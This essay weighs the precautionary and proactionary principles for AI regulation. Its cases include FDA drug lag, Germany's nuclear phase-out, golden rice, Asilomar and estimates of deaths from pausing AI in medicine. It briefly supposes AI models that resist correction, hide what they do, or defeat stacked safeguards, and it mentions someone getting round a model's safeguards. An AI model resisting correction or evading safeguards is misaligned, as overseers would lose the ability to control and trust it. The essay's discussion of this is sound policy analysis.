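| Somebody finds a way round the safeguards | Anthropic withdraws the model until it can show that a repair works | The government must show that the harm is likely and severe, and then restrict no more than necessary |
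| The repair passes its tests | Anthropic releases the model again | The government ends any restriction |

Supporters of milder precaution, such as the European Commission, also count the harm of waiting. They still disagree with More about what to do when nobody can show how likely a technology is to cause harm. In a criminal trial, the defendant goes free if the prosecution can't prove its case. With AI, More would likewise let the company go ahead, while a supporter of precaution would make it wait.

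The government's conduct doesn't fit either principle very well. More wants decision makers to explain their methods and listen to those affected, and European officials who invoke precaution have to act proportionately and treat similar companies alike. But *Statement on the US government directive* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (Chilson and Thierer, 2026) compares the order to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk, and asks Congress for a law with clear standards. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) also suggests that the government's approach might be worse than an FDA for AI. Ball doesn't propose such an agency, but notes that the real FDA has to explain its refusals in writing and that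 companies can appeal.

So some of the people who most dislike licensing would still prefer a predictable law to a freedom that officials can cancel overnight. The argument about licensing continued through the summer. In August, the former White House adviser David Sacks compared AI licensing to the offices that issue American driving licences, according to the title of Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*.

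The case gives More some support. Outsiders found a flaw, the company repaired it, and customers got the model back. But Anthropic could withdraw Fable because it ran the model on computers it controlled. If it had published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, it could not have recalled the copies. Amazon's researchers might also have found the flaw before the release if they had had enough time with the model.

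### Errors that nobody can take back

Max More is closer to Jonas than his attack on precaution suggests, because he gives irreversible or persistent harms priority over temporary ones. He also says officials should give a harm less weight the more feasible it is to adapt to it. Extinction would keep its full weight under this rule, because nobody can adapt to it.

But More also puts known threats ahead of hypothetical ones, immediate threats ahead of distant ones and more certain threats ahead of less certain ones. Extinction caused by AI would be irreversible, but it is also hypothetical and uncertain. Suppose a government can prevent either a disease that will certainly kill 2 million people or a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI kills all 8 billion, but not both. The expected death toll from AI is 8 million, so More's preference for the measure with the highest expected value favours preventing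 the AI threat, but his preference for known threats favours preventing the disease. He doesn't explain which preference should take priority when they conflict.

Jonas would deal with the AI danger if it were well grounded. Max More could reach the same answer if he ranked expected value above triage. The two would then disagree mainly about dangers short of catastrophe.

The deeper disagreement is about learning. More thinks that people learn by acting, and that a society that stops experimenting loses the chance to get better at handling technology. Thierer adds that precaution can lead people to miss dangers as well as exaggerate them, since some problems show up only in use. He cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people who insist on knowing every result beforehand could never act.

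Thierer takes people's poor foresight as a reason to experiment, whereas Jonas took it as a reason for restraint, because some failed experiments cannot be undone. Both can be right about different technologies. People can learn from a program that misreads scans, because they notice the error and survive it.

Repairing a model is also easier than repairing the harm people have done with it. Suppose a flaw lets a criminal get help in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, users start a million sessions a day, and the company takes three days to withdraw the model. If this leads to 30 crimes and each costs its victims $50,000, the total is $1.5 million, which the company can pay. More's common-law approach handles this sort of case well. But if one of the 30 criminals got help with making a contagious virus, the virus could keep spreading after the company withdrew the model. The damage might be far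 more than the company could ever pay, and compensation would be impossible if everyone died.

More might answer that companies can build in several safeguards. In an online debate in January 2026 between More, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others, some participants defended the "Swiss cheese" approach of stacking imperfect safeguards, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). If three safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together only once in 1,000 times, but if the same trick defeats all three, that rises to once in 10. Yudkowsky, who thinks that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, rejects this approach. A system more capable than its designers might well find a trick that defeats every safeguard, though that is a reason to test whether the safeguards are independent rather than to give up on them.

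A company can also learn on a smaller scale by giving a model to a few hundred chosen users, watching what goes wrong, and then widening access. Fuller would object that only the real world is an adequate test. A few hundred users will miss some problems that a few hundred million would find, but the problems they do find will have done much less harm. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, criticised More for implying that people must either try to stop advanced AI or hurry to get its benefits. More's own principle allows a middle course, since it calls for proportionate measures and later review.

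Small trials don't fully resolve Jonas's concern. A danger may appear only once a system is capable enough to do serious harm, or once so many people depend on it that nobody can switch it off. Trials with weaker models or fewer users could all go well, and the first failure could still come too late to correct.

### How much to know before acting

Britt Holbrook and Adam Briggle, then at the University of North Texas, think that More exaggerates the difference between the two principles. Their example is hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which extracts oil and gas by forcing liquid into rock. In 1947 engineers pumped 1,000 gallons of thickened gasoline into a gas well in Kansas, with poor results. As far as production was concerned, they knew enough to justify another experiment, and by 1949 they had treated 332 wells and raised average production by 75 percent. They knew much less about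 what the method might do to groundwater.

Holbrook and Briggle place the proactionary and precautionary principles on a scale of how much people should know before they act. Releasing an unknown chemical everywhere without studying it would be a caricature of More's position, as demanding complete knowledge would be of precaution. Both sides accept that some inspection is needed, though supporters of precaution want it earlier in a technology's development than More does. Both also allow restrictions when the danger is great enough, so they could easily end up with similar policies.

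This seems right about most technologies, but it helps less with the dangers that worried Jonas, because we may get the missing knowledge only after the disaster. Moving a little further along the scale doesn't solve that problem.

Holbrook and Briggle also suggest that people discuss the "burden of risk" instead of arguing about the burden of proof. They want to settle who should do the research, who will suffer if things go wrong, and who will have to limit the damage. The company behind an AI model might pay for testing, but the owners of hacked computers would bear much of the harm, and many of them would never have used the model. Discussing this openly would show how unevenly the risks and profits are shared. A company has little reason to look for harms to strangers unless somebody makes it responsible for them.

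Holbrook and Briggle warn against treating either principle as a procedure that produces decisions by itself. People with settled views can use the same principle for opposite ends. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is cautious about fracking but eager for wind and solar power, and a libertarian may favor precaution when someone wants to drill next door. Holbrook and Briggle also claim that people who act on a predetermined principle aren't really acting, because they haven't chosen for themselves. That seems too strong. People often bind themselves in advance because they expect to be tempted, and a laboratory racing its competitors has good reason to fix its limits before it knows what it would gain by crossing them.

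The German theologian Wolfgang Huber reached a similar view of precaution from a position much closer to Jonas in *After Fukushima* (Huber, 2012), a response to the nuclear accident in Japan the previous year. He answers both Sunstein and More. He agrees with Sunstein that making innovators prove the absence of risk is self-defeating, since supporters of precaution don't believe in a world without risk either. But he thinks giving critics the whole burden of proof would be equally wrong. He wants both sides to argue their case in an open public process, and politicians to decide on ethical grounds which side deserves more weight.

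Huber objects to Sunstein's reliance on expert calculation. He borrows an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in which a player catches a high ball by watching it and running so that the angle of sight stays constant, without calculating the ball's path. Huber takes this to show that a rule of thumb can be rational, and he sees Jonas's heuristics of fear the same way. The comparison is only partly convincing, since the player's rule is reliable because it has worked on thousands of balls, and nobody has had any practice at avoiding extinction by AI.

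More has published a long list of inventions, from the aeroplane and aspirin to vaccines, that he thinks precaution would have blocked. Huber replies that these examples count only against excessive use of the precautionary principle. He regards precaution as a criterion for examining proposals and looking for alternatives, and thinks it can't settle a decision alone. Like More, he also wants people to revise their decisions as knowledge improves. This is a fair defence of precaution in Huber's sense, but it gives up the distinctive part of Jonas's rule, that the bad forecast should settle the matter when humanity is at stake.

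Sharing the burden of proof also leaves open what happens during the public discussion. A company either releases its model or doesn't, so one side gets its way in the meantime. If the discussion takes a year and a model is obsolete after 15 months, that side may effectively get its way altogether.

One solution is to let the burden of proof depend on whether people could undo a mistake. Critics would have to make the case against a model if its developer can withdraw it and people can repair its likely harms, but the developer would have to make the case for a model that might cause an irreversible catastrophe. Castro, McLaughlin and Thierer already make exceptions for catastrophes, and More gives priority to irreversible harms, so none of them has an obvious reason to reject this rule.

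They would still disagree about which models belong in which group, and somebody has to decide before the release. It seems reasonable to make the developer show that its model belongs in the safer group, since the developer knows the model best and can release it later if the worry proves unfounded. The developer may lose only some revenue by waiting, but a patient who needs a treatment the model would have helped to find may die in the meantime.

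## What past precaution cost and what it prevented

American patients have waited longer for new drugs since 1962, when Congress tightened the law after the thalidomide disaster, and economists have tried to estimate the harm from the delay. Before then, companies only had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. The 1962 amendments also required them to prove that it worked, and gave the agency more control over human trials. If precaution holds back progress, as More says, the effect should be visible in drug development.

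The best-known study is by the economist Sam Peltzman, published in 1973. According to his figures, as given in Stanford University course notes, companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the amendments, and blamed the amendments for the shortfall. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he found that they doubled the cost of developing a drug and imposed a net cost of $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. The proportion of ineffective drugs didn't fall, although the law was meant to keep them out.

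The amendments probably don't explain the whole drop. Companies in Britain, which had no comparable law in the 1960s, also got fewer new drugs for their research money, though the decline was less steep than in America. Peltzman judged a drug's value largely by how much people bought, which is a poor guide when neither doctors nor patients can tell whether the drug works.

Thalidomide supports the amendments less than people tend to assume. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with malformed limbs or other damage. Very few were American, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer working under the old law, kept asking for better safety data. The case for checking safety before sale is therefore very strong, but it doesn't extend to the proof of effectiveness that Congress added.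 Reason reports that Peltzman did consider what it would be worth to prevent another such disaster through two more years of testing.

Critics use the term "drug lag" for the delay between a drug's release abroad and its release in the United States. One of them, the pharmacologist William Wardell, estimated that practolol, a heart drug already on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that practolol damaged some patients' eyes and caused severe scarring inside the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Americans were lucky to have missed practolol, but Wardell had a point about the delay, because other drugs of the same type, the beta blockers, proved both safe enough and very useful.

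More recent evidence also favours speed, at least in some cases. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. It also finds that easier approval of generic drugs after 2017 lowered prices enough to outweigh the weaker incentive to develop new drugs. But delay does the most harm in a pandemic, so the vaccine result is weak evidence about ordinary years.

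### Two errors and their victims

A regulator can err by approving something harmful or by withholding something useful. With a given set of tests, reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose companies submit 100 drugs, of which 60 are useful and 40 harmful. A lenient standard lets through 55 useful drugs and 15 harmful ones, while a strict standard lets through 35 useful drugs and 3 harmful ones. The strict standard keeps 12 more harmful drugs from patients, but also 20 more useful ones. Which standard is better depends on what each drug does. Better tests could reduce both errors, but they take time and money, and patients have to wait for the results.

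The victims of a bad drug approval are easier to identify than the victims of a delay. The mother of a child harmed by thalidomide can remember taking the pills, and there is a company to sue. When someone dies of heart disease because a drug came three years late, the family doesn't know that a drug would have helped. Often the company never developed the drug, so nobody can know. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, observe that it is hard to feel the absence of what we never had, although life without it may be much worse.

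Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that he couldn't find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug. This encourages officials to be cautious, because they will face hearings if they approve another thalidomide but will probably hear nothing if they delay a good drug.

### What Germany got for closing its reactors

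Germany had 17 nuclear reactors when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011. Within months the government had closed eight of them and decided to close the rest by 2022. (The last three ran until April 2023.)

Chancellor Angela Merkel asked the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply (2011) for advice. The commission held that giving priority to the size of a possible disaster, even an unlikely one, is no less rational than multiplying its size by its probability. Some people reject nuclear power outright for this reason, while others are willing to compare its risks with those of other fuels. The commission thought both groups could accept a phase-out within about a decade, because safer ways to produce electricity were available. Critics suspected that Merkel wanted a moral justification for a decision already made, because the proposed date was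 close to the one an earlier government had negotiated in 2000.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the effects of the closures up to 2017, by which time ten reactors had shut. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from German power plants to predict how much each plant would have produced with and without the phase-out. The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Coal replaced more than half of that, and gas and imports replaced most of the rest.

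| Effect of the phase-out | Cost in billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| More expensive electricity production | 1.6 |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total | About 12 |

The first row is the cost of about 1,100 extra deaths a year, at $7.9 million each. At $3 million per life, the total is still $6.4 billion. The phase-out failed the test even when Jarvis and colleagues combined that lower value with a tenfold increase in the cost of accidents and waste per unit of electricity.

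They also worked out how likely a disaster would have to be for the phase-out to break even. They assumed that it brought the closures forward by ten years and so reduced nuclear output over 21 years in all, at a total cost of about $250 billion. The highest estimates of what Fukushima cost are around $750 billion, so the closures would break even if they had about a one in three chance of preventing an accident of that size. They cite another estimate that there is a 50 percent chance of such an accident somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had under 4 percent of the world's reactors, so its share of the risk over 21 years is roughly 1 percent or less. A risk-averse person might treat a 1 percent chance as if it were 2 or even 5 percent, but the chance would have to be more than 30 percent for the phase-out to break even.

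The death toll is less certain than it sounds, because nobody can identify the people who died. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, their estimate of the cost of the deaths fell by half, to $4.3 billion. In the version published two years later, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the total cost of the phase-out at €3–8 billion a year. Other estimates vary even more. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* attributes 5,800 avoidable deaths to the policy, while *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, from the campaign group WePlanet, attributes 19,200.

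Germany could also have closed coal plants first and reactors later, so much of the cost came from the order it chose. Still, it chose that order out of fear of an accident. The commission's advice depended on safer alternatives being available, but coal replaced much of the lost electricity.

I don't think this refutes putting the size of the disaster first, but it shows how much harm that can do when the disaster is terrible but limited. Fukushima did enormous damage, but Japan survived it. Jonas counted reactors among the apocalyptic threats, and a government that followed him on this would have accepted a steady loss of life to avoid an accident that could not have ended humanity.

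Hardly anyone noticed the deaths from coal smoke, even though power plants caused them. This also complicates the idea that people notice the harm a technology does and overlook the harm of going without it. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people can trace a nuclear accident to a particular reactor, whereas smoke from many chimneys slightly raises the risk for millions. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out.

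### Twenty-five years of golden rice

In 2000 the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced golden rice, which is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, mostly in poor countries, and many of them die soon afterwards. No country approved golden rice for farming until the Philippines did in 2021. In April 2024 a Philippine appeals court applied an almost pure form of strong precaution when it revoked the permit until government agencies could prove that the crop was safe.

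The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade in India alone. Regulation and protest were responsible for some of those lost years, but probably not most of the early ones, because the rice wasn't ready. The original version contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and a better one appeared only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross it into local varieties, and an early favourite gave disappointing harvests in field trials, so farmers might not have grown it. Vitamin capsules had also reduced vitamin A deficiency in some places, so the rice would have prevented less harm there.

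The court's decision is harder to excuse, because by then regulators in several countries had judged the rice safe to eat. People who can afford a varied diet lose nothing when a court bans the rice. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar warn that a desire for security can become a self-indulgence that only wealthy societies can afford.

### How many alarms were false

Defenders of precaution have collected their own evidence. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a volume of cases, including asbestos, in which governments had ignored a warning. It reports a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965, when the link to cancer was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993 would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims. The editors also invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones.

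In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for cases that critics had described as false alarms and found 88. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected danger and scientists now had high confidence (at least 67 percent) that the danger wasn't there. Hansen and Tickner list the verdicts in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume of *Late Lessons*.

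| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Scientists still don't know | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution would have created another danger | 6 | Banning nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

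The swine flu alarm began when a new virus infected twelve soldiers at an American army base, killing one. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The pandemic never came. The government spent over $100 million on the programme and probably about as much again on lawsuits.

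The other false alarms did less harm. American regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but the mechanism turned out not to apply to people. They also stopped approving new uses of food irradiation for about twenty years, although it kills dangerous bacteria. In 1971, officials expected a crop disease to be as destructive as it had been the year before, so they had farmers plant extra corn.

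Four false alarms in 88 cases is evidence in favor of precaution, but the count depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, the count would rise to 36, or 41 percent. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also thinks the study was too quick to call dangers real. For example, the study counted an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. On the other hand, the 88 cases came mostly from opponents of regulation, who had good reason to choose their strongest examples of false alarms.

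A bigger problem is that a precaution can address a real danger and still do more harm than it prevents. Nuclear power doesn't count as a false alarm, because reactor accidents do happen, so the study's results would leave out the deaths from German coal smoke. They would also leave out a patient who died waiting for a good drug. The study is evidence against the claim that regulators mostly chase imaginary dangers, but not against Peltzman's argument.

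Hansen and Tickner also argue that precaution can stimulate innovation. Worries about saccharin helped companies bring out other sweeteners, and the swine flu programme left the country with a better system for tracking disease. Todt and Luján (2014), in *Analyzing Precautionary Regulation*, agree that precaution doesn't necessarily curtail innovation. These examples are enough to refute the claim that it always does. But companies that spend money replacing one sweetener can't spend it on something else, and nobody has measured what they would have invented otherwise.

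Hansen and Tickner think regulators are usually too slow to act, because admitting a danger creates work and provokes lawsuits from industry. Their view can be reconciled with Schmidt's experience at the FDA, because they were describing different systems. A company can't sell a new drug until officials approve it, so an official who does nothing keeps it off the market. For most of the twentieth century, companies could sell a new chemical until officials stopped them, so doing nothing left it on sale. Doing nothing was the safer choice for the official in both systems. AI companies have mostly released models without needing permission, which suggests that regulators are more likely to act too late than too soon, though a licensing system like the FDA's could reverse that.

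### Warnings that worked

When people heed a warning and prevent the harm, they also remove some of the evidence that the warning was right. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, the worst damage never came, and some critics later listed the warning as a scare. In a passage the Claremont Review of Books quotes, Jonas called deriding "alarmists" in this way "the height of injustice".

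People can tell a successful warning from a mistaken one by checking the mechanism or by looking at a place that ignored the warning. Scientists measured the ozone hole over Antarctica and worked out the chemistry, so we can show that the critics are wrong about ozone. We can also show that the swine flu alarm was false, because the virus didn't reappear anywhere in the world that winter, even in countries that hadn't vaccinated anyone.

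Only the first method works for a danger to the whole species, because no unaffected country would remain for comparison. Researchers can test whether today's AI models resist correction or hide what they are doing, which provides evidence about the mechanism. But if governments halted more capable systems and nothing terrible happened, both sides would claim that the outcome proved them right.

### The biologists who stopped for seven months

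In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues everywhere to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that someone would give ordinary bacteria genes for toxins, for resistance to antibiotics, or from viruses that cause cancer, and that the bacteria would escape. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. The more dangerous an experiment looked, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for some work researchers had to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside. A few experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them as the feared dangers did not appear.

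Recombinant DNA research did not freeze. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, started in 1976. Two years later, its scientists and their partners had engineered bacteria to produce human insulin, and the FDA approved the insulin in 1982.

This halt is a good counterexample to the claim that any halt kills a science, but it was very mild. It lasted seven months and covered only some experiments, and a conference was already planned to reconsider it. Few biologists were involved, most of them knew one another, and they relied on public grants, so they had much less to lose by stopping than an AI company does. Diabetics could still get insulin from pigs and cattle, so the delay probably caused few deaths.

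It's harder to say what the moratorium achieved. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later decided that the worry was mistaken. He may have been right about the bacteria, but nobody knew that in 1974, and it took years of careful experiments to find out. A seven-month delay seems a small sacrifice to avoid having to guess.

### What the record can say about AI

In all these cases, the harm was limited. Thalidomide, asbestos and Fukushima did terrible damage, but society survived, counted the victims and changed the rules. The record is therefore fairly good evidence of the harm precaution can do, since withheld drugs and dirtier air do much the same harm whatever people were afraid of. It is much weaker evidence of how valuable precaution is against human extinction, since no list of past alarms can include a warning of extinction that came true.

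A precaution that does too much harm to justify against a small danger may be justified against a larger one. At 1,100 deaths a year, the German phase-out would cause about 23,000 deaths over 21 years, which is far too many for the accident risk it removed. If a precaution against AI caused as many deaths, it would save an equal number of expected lives by reducing the chance of extinction by about 3 in a million, counting only the 8 billion people alive now. If it caused a hundred times as many, it would have to reduce the chance by about 3 in 10,000. Many people who worry about AI think the danger is far greater than that. But they would still have to show that the particular precaution reduces it, and the German case is a reason not to assume that it does. Closing a reactor certainly prevents an accident at that reactor, but halting one AI company may move the work to a less careful one.

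## What delaying AI would cost medicine and science

Halting AI could lead to far more deaths than Germany's reactor closures did, if better models would soon lead to cures for diseases that kill millions. The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the harshest version of this objection in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls the deaths that the unbuilt AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He thinks AI can fix causes of death such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

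Fortune (2023) replied by asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end. Both are fair questions. The word "murder" is also hard to defend, since companies use a lot of computing power for advertising and video games that could have gone to drug research, and hardly anyone calls that murder. But the objection doesn't depend on that word. If people would die during a pause whom a better model would have saved, their deaths count against the pause.

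Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its economic value. If that share holds for AI, a pause that costs an AI company $1 billion costs everyone else $49 billion, so the company's losses greatly understate what society gives up. But 2 percent is an average, and the harms of a dangerous technology also fall mostly on people other than its creators.

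### Fitting a century of medicine into ten years

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives the most detailed account of what might be lost. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that powerful AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He doesn't share Andreessen's view of caution. He says he usually talks about AI's risks because market forces will probably deliver many of the benefits anyway, while the risks depend heavily on what people do.

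He defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment. Companies could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The 5 to 10 years begin only once this AI exists.

Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half the progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks more talent could speed up these discoveries at least tenfold, for several reasons. The same few researchers often make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit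 genes with it. And most don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

He predicts no more than a tenfold speedup because cells and animals grow at their own speed, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year.

If he is right, doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease and most cancer, and people might live to about 150. (Jonas might not have counted all of this as a gain, since he feared that a world without death would also be a world without newcomers.)

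Amodei says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that pace, they would fall by about 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100, still short of the 95 percent reduction he thinks possible. But cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so even a 64 percent reduction would save millions.

### What AI had achieved by late 2026

The most advanced test of an AI-designed medicine involves rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and makes it steadily harder to breathe. According to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*, one of Insilico Medicine's AI programs picked the protein to target and another designed the molecule. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fallen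 by 20.3 millilitres on a placebo.

That trial had only 71 patients, divided among four groups. The next one, a Phase 3 trial, will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) gave the first patient a dose in September and calls the trial the world's first Phase 3 test of a drug from generative AI. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, was careful about the drug's prospects, telling reporters what it would mean "if we outperform the standard of care" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). So far, only trial participants can have benefited from the drug.

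The evidence on diagnosis is a stronger demonstration of what AI can do. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act like a panel of doctors, questioning the patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. In the test, the system or a physician worked through written cases, receiving more information on request.

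| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80 percent of the time and physicians 47 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The physicians were generalists working alone, but hospitals normally send the hardest cases to specialists or a team.

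These results didn't affect any patient's health. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO would make 33 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients. If one in ten of those extra diagnoses improved the patient's outcome, about three in every 100 patients would benefit, but none would if their diseases had no treatment. Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO with real patients at a Boston hospital but, as EconoTimes notes, hasn't given a start date.

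A capable AI can produce finished results more easily in mathematics than in medicine. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems, and a computer can check a proof without recruiting volunteers or waiting for cells to grow, obstacles that he expects to slow medicine down.

Fast progress on theorems would support his view that more intelligence can speed up discovery enormously, but it would be weak evidence about how soon patients will benefit. A pause that delayed a proof by a year would set back knowledge but wouldn't directly cause deaths, because a proof doesn't itself cure anyone.

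### Estimating the deaths from a delay

Since nobody has yet measured many lives saved by advanced AI, any estimate of the cost of delay has to rest on a forecast. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose that mature AI-driven medicine would prevent a share *s* of those deaths, and that each year of a pause delays the treatments by a fraction *f* of a year. Then

deaths per year of pause = 62 million × *s* × *f*.

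If *s* is 5 percent and a one-year pause delays treatments by a full year, the pause leads to 3.1 million deaths. If it delays them by only a tenth of a year, because trials and rollout limit how soon patients get them, it leads to 310,000.

| Share of deaths that AI-driven medicine would prevent | The whole delay reaches patients | A tenth of it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620,000 | 62,000 |
| 5% | 3.1 million | 310,000 |
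| 15% | 9.3 million | 930,000 |

The highest estimate in the table is 150 times the lowest. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the two numbers that are multiplied by each other and by the 62 million. An error of 2 million in the 62 million would change the result by only 3 percent.

The share is harder to estimate. If Amodei is right about cancer, preventing 95 percent of cancer deaths would reduce deaths worldwide by about 15 percent, before counting any other disease. Some of those people would soon die of something else, but 5 percent still looks cautious by his forecast. Someone who thinks AI will help medicine about as much as earlier computers did might choose 1 percent or less. The results from 2026 don't show which share is correct. Rentosertib could fail its trial, and even if it succeeds, it treats one fairly rare disease.

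Most of the deaths caused by a pause would come long after it ended. Suppose AI-driven medicine took 20 years to go from saving nobody to saving 3.1 million people a year, growing at a steady rate. If it started a year late, it would save 155,000 fewer people in each of those 20 years, or 3.1 million in total. A government that saw no change in the death rate during the pause could therefore wrongly conclude that the pause had been harmless.

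Human researchers would keep working during a pause. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, as Amodei assumes, they would make as much progress in a two-year pause as AI would have made in 0.2 years. The pause would therefore set discovery back by 1.8 years instead of two. This reduces the estimate by a tenth, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Counting deaths can also mislead, because medicine can only postpone them. A cure might give a child 70 more years and an 85-year-old two, so curing a childhood infection would do far more good per death postponed than curing a disease of extreme old age. If the average gain were ten years, 3.1 million deaths would mean 31 million years of life lost.

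The formula gives large death tolls even for short delays. Going by the middle row of the table, a rule that held all progress back by two weeks for safety testing would lead to about 119,000 deaths if the whole delay reached patients, or 12,000 if a tenth of it did. But a company can usually train its next model while it tests the current one, so each model comes out two weeks late and the lag doesn't grow. If each test also held up work on the next model, the lag after ten models would be 20 weeks. Medical researchers might lose no time if they could use a model while the company was still testing it for public release.

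Finally, the formula leaves out any harm that more capable AI would do. If it helped somebody start an epidemic, the pause would save some lives as well. (Whether a large number of postponed cures could justify a risk of extinction is a separate question.)

### How much of a pause reaches patients

A short pause in AI can delay treatments even though trials take years, because testing can't start until researchers discover the drug. If an Alzheimer's drug needs eight years of testing and researchers discover it a year late, patients will get it a year late.

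A pause matters less when promising drugs are already waiting for trials. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and have 300 waiting. If AI suggests no new drugs for a year, the hospitals will still test 100. Some people with rare diseases may be worse off because nobody has proposed a drug for them yet, but most patients will notice no difference for some time. Such a queue seems likely if AI speeds up discovery as much as Amodei expects and trials don't speed up with it.

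But a better model might find better drug candidates as well as more of them. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If a better model could predict enough of these failures to raise the success rate to two in ten, the same 100 trials would produce 20 useful drugs instead of 10. A pause would then deprive patients of about ten drugs a year, even with a long queue. So the fraction *f* depends a good deal on whether new models mainly produce more candidates or better ones.

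Trials also limit how much patients gain from faster discovery. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total drops from 12 years to 8.4, a saving of only 30 percent. The new trial of rentosertib involves 52 weeks of treatment, and AI can't shorten that, however intelligent it is.

Amodei's answer is that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect the benefit. The number required falls with the square of the effect, so if a drug works twice as well, a trial of 500 patients can be as informative as one of 2,000. He points out that mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 won approval in nine months, and argues that two months would have been enough.

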